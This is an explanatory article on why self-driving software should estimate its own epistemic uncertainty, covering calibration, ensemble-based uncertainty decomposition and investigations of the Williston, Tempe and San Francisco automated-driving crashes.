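# Epistemic uncertainty in self-driving cars: why researchers want vehicles to measure what they do not know

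## What does it mean for a driving system to be uncertain?

The software in a self-driving car does some or all of the driving, using information from cameras and other sensors. This information is always incomplete. Rain can blur the image, for example, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian about to step out from behind it. Researchers have therefore tried to build software that also measures how much to trust each of its estimates about the scene. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call such a measure indispensable for safe autonomous driving. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, rather than from noise, is called epistemic uncertainty.

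### From sensors to steering

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and a localisation module works out the car's position on a map. A perception module turns the data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path for the car, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

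This division makes faults fairly easy to trace, because engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next, but it also loses information at the handovers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner may work from simplified abstractions that leave out part of what the sensors recorded. Uncertainty can be lost in the same way. If the perception module scores an object 0.55 for "cyclist" and 0.45 for "road sign" but passes on only the label "cyclist", the planner receives the same message as it would if the "cyclist" score were 0.99.

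In end-to-end driving, engineers train one learned system to do the whole job, using errors in the final driving to correct every layer. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla took this approach in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the stack from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network. The term has since broadened, and Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems that keep recognisable internal stages, as long as training ties those stages to the final plan.

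Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design somewhere in between. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses one component to fuse camera, lidar and radar data and a second, a model of images and language, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose trajectories, which a separate onboard layer checks. The company trains these parts together but keeps explicit objects inside the system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that people cannot easily understand the decisions of a network that maps raw pixels straight to steering. Waymo is arguing for its own product, but explicit objects do give engineers something to attach an uncertainty estimate to ("person, 60%"). Without them, engineers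 must attach the estimate to the planned path or to internal quantities that are much harder to interpret.

### Who supervises, and under what conditions

How much the software's own uncertainty matters depends on whether a human is supervising. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard classification, with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise. SAE calls this "partial driving automation", though people commonly call it driver assistance. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, and SAE calls them automated driving systems. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that a Level 3 system may still ask its user to take over, perhaps with a few seconds'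 notice, whereas Level 4 and 5 systems never require this.

A car's SAE level depends on the role its design gives the human and has little to do with how well the car drives. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The products that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++" can handle most of a city trip, but they remain driver assistance because a person is supposed to notice when the car misreads a scene. A Level 4 car may have nobody on board with that duty, so its software has to detect the error without help.

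Developers also restrict a system to an operational design domain, the conditions they designed it for, defined by road type, geographic area, weather, speed and time of day. Waymo's service in Austin, for example, began inside a bounded area that the company enlarged in steps. Such a definition cannot list everything a car might encounter. A sofa on a dry motorway at noon may be well within the domain and still be an unplanned scenario, one that the developers neither specified nor tested.

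### Why an output score is not a probability of being right

Most perception software already attaches a number to each object, and it is tempting to think that this number settles the matter. A classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into a fixed list of classes, first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

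A classifier might give the classes "person", "cyclist" and "post" raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, which have the form of probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1. Halving all the raw scores lowers the top score to 0.74 but doesn't change which class scores highest, so the classifier is right exactly as often as before. 0.936 and 0.74 cannot both be the chance that it is right, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

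The property that the scores would need is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the stated confidence:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure how far a system is from this standard, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is called the expected calibration error.

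Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same set of images. The small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training raises its confidence because that is the only way left to reduce its training error. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature, which engineers fit on data held back from training. The halving above used a temperature of 2.

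The finding that neural networks are overconfident has been widely repeated, but it is not always true of newer ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers and found that the best of the newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated. Some networks are clearly overconfident. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of an image-based vehicle detector whose scores were too close to 0 and 1. It is safer to say that a softmax score is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

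Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons why a classifier's probabilities can be a poor measure of its uncertainty. The first is that training aims at correct answers, not calibrated probabilities. This is only partly true, because the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes, and Minderer and colleagues note that minimising it with unlimited data would produce a perfectly calibrated model. However, real training sets are finite and networks overfit them. The second reason seems more serious for a car. The classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". If its classes are person, cyclist and post, and a horse walks into the road, the probabilities of those three classes must still sum to 1. Developers cannot simply add a class for everything else, because they have no data that represents it.

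The horse is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. Distribution shift is a broader term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a car trained on the streets of San Francisco and then deployed in a Boston winter. A car's own driving can also cause a shift. Guan and colleagues describe how a network that imitates human drivers may drift slightly off the path a human would take, reach positions that are rare in its training data, and make larger errors there.

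Calibration that holds on familiar data can fail after a shift. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error generally grows as images become more corrupted, though more slowly in newer designs. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report early results on road scenes from an ongoing project. They used images from clear days to set an object detector's score threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the score as a measure of uncertainty, because darkness is one of the most foreseeable shifts.

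### Noise and ignorance

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't distinguish between two reasons a system can be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from randomness or noise, and it remains no matter how much data engineers train the model on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

Raindrops on a camera lens cause aleatoric uncertainty. The drops cover the pixels that would have shown whether a grey shape is a person or a post. A network trained on more pictures taken through wet lenses can learn how often such shapes turn out to be people, but more training cannot restore the detail missing from this picture. Feng and colleagues give night-time camera images and a distant object that returns only a few lidar points as other examples.

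Their example of the second is the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. The image may be perfectly sharp, but a network trained on European streets has had almost no examples to learn from. Several thousand labelled pictures of tricycles would largely fix the problem.

A tricycle in the rain involves both kinds of uncertainty, and the boundary between them is less firm than the examples suggest. Radar works through heavy rain, so adding one may remove a doubt that no amount of training could remove from a camera-only system. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the usual split "a modeling convention" in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on it.

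The convention does at least give a way to calculate. A single softmax score cannot separate the two kinds, but several models can. Suppose engineers have a number of networks, all trained for the same task and all plausible in light of the data (there are various ways to get them), and put one question to each: is this a person or not? The doubt in an answer p can be expressed as its entropy, in bits:

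H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. For M models with answers p₁ to p_M and average answer p̄, the total splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the entropy of the models' average answer, which measures the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' answers, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

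| Probability of "person" from the models | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half 70%, half 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| All 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, every model outputs 50%. The average is therefore 50% and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement. The wet lens might produce this row if all the models have learned that such a blur is a person about half the time. In the second row, half the models output 99% and half output 1%, so the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each model has an entropy of only 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bit, and the remaining 0.92 bit comes from disagreement. Every model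 is nearly certain, but half of them must be wrong. Ideally, models would disagree like this about an object that is new to all of them, because the training data did little to determine the answer. But they can also agree on a mistake, as in the last row.

A planner that received only the average could not distinguish the first three rows. The rows differ in how widely the models' estimates spread around that average. This spread is second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about a probability itself. In the first row, the models agree that the probability of a person is 50%. In the second, 50% is the midpoint between two incompatible estimates, and more training data would probably resolve the disagreement.

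The same idea applies to quantities such as distance, with variance in place of entropy. If every model predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the total variance is 25 square metres and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. If half the models estimate 15 metres and half estimate 25, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the total variance is 26 square metres, of which 25 comes from disagreement.

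### The vehicle's uncertainty and the engineers'

All of these quantities describe runtime uncertainty, the vehicle's own uncertainty about the current scene, estimated while driving. The car's developers and regulators also have to judge whether it is safe at all, and their uncertainty about that judgment is called assurance uncertainty. This uncertainty can arise long before any car is driven. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a team that misunderstands the environment in which its system will work and so writes the wrong requirements. Engineers look for gaps of this kind as part of their work under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

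A car's runtime uncertainty can differ from its engineers' uncertainty about how it will behave. A car with a wet lens may have high runtime uncertainty at a junction even though its engineers have ample evidence that it slows down properly in such conditions. Another car may have low runtime uncertainty because its models agree in scene after scene, even though its engineers have tested it in only one city and have little idea how it would perform in another.

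They are still connected, because engineers must also vouch for the runtime estimate. Rudner and Toner argue that nobody can verify in advance how well a system will estimate its own chances of error in novel conditions, since testers cannot expose it to every kind of situation in which it might do badly. Adding such an estimate may well make a car safer, but engineers then also have to assess whether the estimate will rise when it should.

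## What have investigations of automated-driving crashes found?

Developers rarely publish moment-by-moment records of what their software detected, but investigators can obtain them after a serious crash. Public accounts of three crashes in the United States are detailed enough to show how the software interpreted the scene and handled anything it could not identify. Two come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that determines the probable causes of accidents and issues safety recommendations but does not assign legal blame. The third comes from consultants hired by the car's operator.

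### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car struck the side of the trailer and went underneath it, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, a Tesla system that controls a car's speed and steers it within its lane. Autopilot was Level 2, so he was still responsible for watching the road.

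The popular account of the crash began with a Tesla blog post, quoted by The Next Web (2016), which said that the driver and Autopilot had both missed the trailer because its white side was set against a bright sky. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) was more specific, reporting that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. The computer vision researchers Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal repeated that version in 2017 as a reason for estimating uncertainty. It suits their argument because mistaking a trailer for sky is a perception error, which a good uncertainty estimate might have flagged.

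The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives a different explanation. Investigators found no record that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on but did not activate. Tesla had designed these features to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, including slow and stopped ones, but not to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

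Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, surveyed a dozen manufacturers of automated systems and several suppliers. None indicated that their emergency braking, up to model year 2016, was designed to handle crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing in front of it. In January 2017 the agency closed its investigation without identifying a defect, because the braking had performed as designed. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard, which comes from a system's limitations rather than from a malfunction.

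The bright sky may still have contributed to the crash. Investigators could not check what the camera had recorded of the truck, because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. A witness driving behind the truck said that sun glare was not a problem, but a pale trailer can have low contrast against a pale sky even without glare. However, the NTSB could explain the car's failure to brake without reference to the sky, because the system was not designed to handle crossing traffic.

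Autopilot's cruise control could brake for an object in the car's path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. This rule handled doubt crudely, by accepting agreement between two sensors in place of a confident label. It could not apply at Williston, because the log contained no detection. Without a detection, software also could not have attached an uncertainty estimate to the object. An uncertainty estimate for the whole image might have been high, but the investigation produced no evidence either way.

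The car's driver had plenty of time to react, as the NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime, but a touch of the wheel was enough to restart the warning sequence. The investigators judged wheel contact a poor test of attention, because driving is mainly visual and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where a driver is looking.

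The NTSB named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The owner's manual said the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. The road at Williston had junctions and private driveways. The car had the location and map data to tell these kinds of road apart, but the software still let the driver switch on Autopilot there.

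The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. This restriction would probably have kept Autopilot off at Williston, and it requires no estimate of uncertainty. Tesla already knew that the system could not handle crossing traffic, and a map showed where crossing traffic was likely.

After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and disabled the steering feature for up to an hour if a driver needed three rounds of alerts. According to the NTSB, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a crossing semitrailer and the Tesla's driver died.

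A later federal investigation did concern the problem in the popular account, a car whose cameras have a poor view. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This question concerns runtime uncertainty, largely of the aleatoric kind, as with raindrops on a lens. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, so opening one does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

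### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Unlike the Tesla at Williston, it detected the hazard early. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it first registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The investigators compiled this timeline from Uber's data:

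| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
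| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

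The slight loss of speed before the emergency had nothing to do with the woman. The car was slowing for a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software repeatedly treated the woman as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would, and never that she would walk across the road.

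The label "other" meant an unknown object. The software assigned such objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label was a rudimentary way of representing doubt, but it made the software less cautious when it should have made it more cautious, because an unknown object in a road is at least as likely to move into a car's path as a known one.

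To that extent, the fault was that the system did not use its uncertainty. The object's label changed repeatedly for more than a second, which was good evidence that the classifier was uncertain, but the rule about tracking history made the system discard the object's past positions when the label changed. The timeline doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused the changes. It may have been epistemic, if people pushing bicycles at night were rare in the training data, or partly aleatoric, if the lidar returned too few points for a firm answer. The timeline also doesn't show how close the competing scores were, because it gives only the labels.

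Uber's software also could not assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it did not. Spreading probability more evenly between "stationary" and "along the left lane" would not have helped, because she was doing neither. A classifier with no "none of the above" option has the same weakness, but here it affected the forecast of movement.

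Uber's software had no provision for people crossing between junctions, although the company knew that they did. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had reported such crossings, and Uber's training prepared operators for them.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car had time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly that deceleration could build, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph covers about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it takes to reach full braking, then another 16 metres before it stops, for a total of 42 metres. The woman was nearly 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking then would just about have stopped the car in time, ignoring any delay in the system.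 By the time the software registered an emergency, she was about 22 metres away.

The system then held back from braking for another second. Uber had designed this "action suppression" for situations that required braking beyond the system's limits. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, though the system did not alert her when the delay began. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. If a hazard remained after one second and braking could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

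False alarms are a problem, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in an experimental system. But it found that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had in effect decided that when its software might be wrong about a hazard, the car should carry on and rely on the operator. A better uncertainty estimate could have reduced false alarms enough for Uber to drop the delay, but it could not have helped while that rule remained.

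After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to treat crossing between junctions as a possible goal, and to brake without the one-second delay, even if only to soften an impact. None of the changes the NTSB describes is an uncertainty estimate. Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted her path correctly, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the crash. Uber ran this test itself and evaluated the changes together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

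The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Uber's system switched it off automatically because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

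The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

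Investigators also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for the conditions that allowed this. The company had no safety division and no manager assigned to assess the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it had removed the second operator from each car, which left one person to watch the road and record events. Cameras recorded the operators, but the company rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB linked the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber later restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

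### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco moments after another car had struck her. The taxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Both reviews excluded safety engineering practice. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines into a more critical account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

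The woman was crossing against a signal. The taxi predicted that she would clear its lane before it arrived, and it accelerated while she was still in front of it. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of a Nissan in the next lane. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its forecasts of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between the two. But as at Tempe, the software did not consider the outcome that mattered, in this case a collision between two other road users.

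The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. About a second after the first collision, the taxi's software lost track of her, and from then on it recognised her as a pedestrian only some of the time. She fell into the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, the taxi could still have avoided hitting her by braking at that moment. Instead, it sped up slightly and didn't issue a braking command until half a second later.

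The Cruise car eventually braked for an object it had not identified. Its software had registered "occupied space" ahead, and Cruise had designed it to presume that such an obstacle might be a vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this among the things that went right. Uber had taken the opposite approach to unknown objects. Cruise's cautious default did not require the software to estimate a probability, but it took effect late. Koopman argues that the car should have become cautious much earlier, because it had been tracking a pedestrian who stopped in traffic and was then in a collision a few feet away.

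Cruise staff said it was "unrealistic" to track the woman through such an event and called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, arguing that a robotaxi must be able to respond reasonably to the vast majority of mishaps that other people cause. Exponent acknowledged that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Slowing down next to a collision would not have required the car to predict exactly where the woman would land, which may well have been unrealistic.

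The car made its worst decision after the impact, when it began to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarises Exponent's findings as three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and had its own position wrong. The car classified the collision as a side impact and tried to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a car waits when it cannot continue safely. It had been stationary for only about a twentieth of a second when it began this manoeuvre.

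There was evidence against the side-impact diagnosis. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian near the front of the car, and her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The diagnosis was enough to set the car moving, whatever confidence, if any, the software attached to it. A system that still treated a person under the car as a possibility could have stayed where it was with little downside. This is probably the best example in the three crashes of a decision that should have taken uncertainty into account but did not, although the redactions make it hard to know what the software calculated.

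Another form of self-monitoring did limit the harm. The woman's trapped body resisted the car's movement, and about two seconds after the car set off, one of its front wheels began to spin. The software detected that the car was not moving as it should, entered a degraded mode and brought it gradually to a stop. Otherwise the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres. The software stopped the car without ever identifying the cause of the wheel slip, but the car still took five seconds to come to rest after the wheel began to spin.

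Koopman would have required the car to get permission from remote staff before it moved again. The staff, who were in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that Cruise could have prevented the dragging either by requiring remote permission or by keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still in development.

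Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this crash, like the one at Williston, resulted from an insufficient design. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel attributed Cruise's handling of regulators to poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality, among other failings.

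### How far the evidence reaches

Crash reports are useful for identifying a mechanism, such as the discarded history at Tempe, but they cannot show how often it causes harm. Investigators get detailed data after a crash, but not when the same software loses track of someone and no crash follows. Without those cases, they can't calculate a rate.

After the Williston crash, Tesla said that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, compared with one death per 94 million miles for all US vehicles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, a single death in 130 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from about one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The data were therefore compatible with Autopilot being several times more dangerous than average or many times safer. Tesla was also comparing newer cars, using a feature intended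 mainly for highways, with all vehicles on all roads. The NTSB's list of issues raised by the crash included the need for better safety metrics and exposure data (records of how much and where people use such systems).

The reports also do not show that an uncertainty estimate would have prevented any of these crashes. The simulations by Uber and Volvo tested other remedies. To test an uncertainty estimate, engineers would have to add one to the original software, replay the sensor data and see whether the estimate rose early enough to change what the car did. They would also have to run the same version through many hours of ordinary driving and count how often it braked unnecessarily, since false alarms were the reason for Uber's delay.

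At Williston and Tempe, the designs relied on a person who had stopped paying attention, so even a reliable warning would have helped only if it had regained that person's attention in time or if the car had braked by itself. After Tempe, the NTSB made six recommendations about the organisations involved. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them before granting permits, and asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. These measures address assurance uncertainty, which Uber had done little to reduce before it put the car on the road.

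## Why should a car represent what it does not know?

At Tempe, the software's label for the pedestrian kept changing while the car held its speed. Researchers who want cars to estimate their own uncertainty see failures like this as signs of a general weakness in driving software. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A neural network can be confident and wrong when its input is unfamiliar.
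2. Each stage of the software passes only its best guess to the next.
3. Later stages therefore cannot allow for doubt in earlier ones.
4. Harm is concentrated in unfamiliar situations.
5. So each stage should estimate its doubt and pass it on.

McAllister, Gal and colleagues set out an early version of this argument in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). They cite the popular account of the Williston crash, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

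### From a wrong label to a wrong decision

There is good evidence that networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared a standard image classifier with a version designed to express ignorance, using ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected to expose overconfidence. The standard classifier remained highly confident when it was wrong, while the other version was less confident in its errors. This test cannot show how often a car would make such errors, but the argument holds as long as they happen.

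It is less clear that each stage passes on only its best guess. In 2017, McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that robotics researchers had long used probabilities to locate a vehicle, track objects and combine sensors. They saw a gap in later stages, because most software that labelled the parts of an image gave firm labels, and they knew of no research on prediction modules that accepted uncertain input. In newer end-to-end systems, the stages can exchange much richer signals than a label, but these signals do not necessarily include a usable measure of uncertainty.

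Their main example of the harm a firm label can do is a hypothetical one in which a self-driving car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception module detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the perception module passes on a firm "not signalling", the prediction module has no basis for forecasting a turn, whereas it could include one in its forecast if it received probabilities.

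Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that 0.1% of cars that are not signalling turn across traffic, and 90% of signalling cars do. The perception module puts the chance that the indicator is flashing at 2%. Given only the label "not signalling", the prediction module would forecast a 0.1% chance of a turn. Given the probability, it would forecast 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 1.9%, 19 times as high. This depends on the 2% being roughly right. If an overconfident perception module put the chance at 0.001%, the forecast would stay at about 0.1%. Passing probabilities along the chain doesn't correct them, so McAllister and colleagues also want each network to account for its own epistemic uncertainty.

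A planner can still allow for doubt after an earlier stage has discarded the probability behind a label. It can't recover that probability from the label alone, but it may have other evidence, such as labels that keep changing, as they did at Tempe. It can also be cautious by default, as the Cruise car was with unidentified obstacles.

The claim about harm is the hardest to establish. Shafaei, Kugele, Osman and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that training data tend to under-represent critical situations because these are extremely rare or highly dangerous. This probably makes errors more likely in each such situation, but most harm may still occur elsewhere. If one mile in 10,000 were unfamiliar, and such miles were 100 times as dangerous as ordinary ones, they would account for only about 1% of all harm. Estimating doubt could still be worthwhile if unfamiliar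 situations cause enough harm to justify the effort of recognising them.

McAllister and colleagues recommend that every component accept and produce probabilities, so that the planner can weigh the consequences of plausible mistakes in perception. They favour Bayesian deep learning, which typically treats a network's internal parameters as uncertain and produces a range of answers instead of one. They acknowledge that they had no good way to represent the perception system's epistemic uncertainty efficiently, and that passing on many samples of its output may be too slow for a moving car.

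Uncertainty also grows as a car predicts further ahead. McAllister and colleagues warn that over 3 to 10 seconds, forecasts of where other road users might be could spread across the entire road. A planner designed only to avoid collisions would then never move the car. They suggest forecasting other people's movements together with the car's own, since people react to what the car does.

Shafaei and colleagues propose a simpler design, in which a monitor checks each input against the training data and switches the car to a fail-safe mode if the input is too unusual. This might help a car trained in a country with orderly traffic and deployed in one with chaotic traffic. A firm label could hide a lane change's small chance of collision, so they suggest letting software explore bad outcomes in simulation and compile a list of dangerous situations to check against. They report no tests of these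 monitors, and they assume that engineers already know the right fail-safe action, which might be slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver.

### A braking decision

Suppose a car must decide whether to brake for something that may be a person about to step into the road. Braking costs 1 unit, for the delay and the small risk of a rear-end collision, and hitting a person costs 500. If braking always prevents the collision, and p is the chance of hitting a person by driving on, the car should brake whenever

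500p > 1

The threshold is therefore 1/500, or 0.2%. If the car has one model and it gives a probability of 0.1%, the car drives on.

Now suppose the car has five equally credible models. Four give 0.1% and one gives 5%, so the average is (4 × 0.1% + 5%) / 5, or about 1.1%. The expected loss from driving on is now 5.4, so the car brakes.

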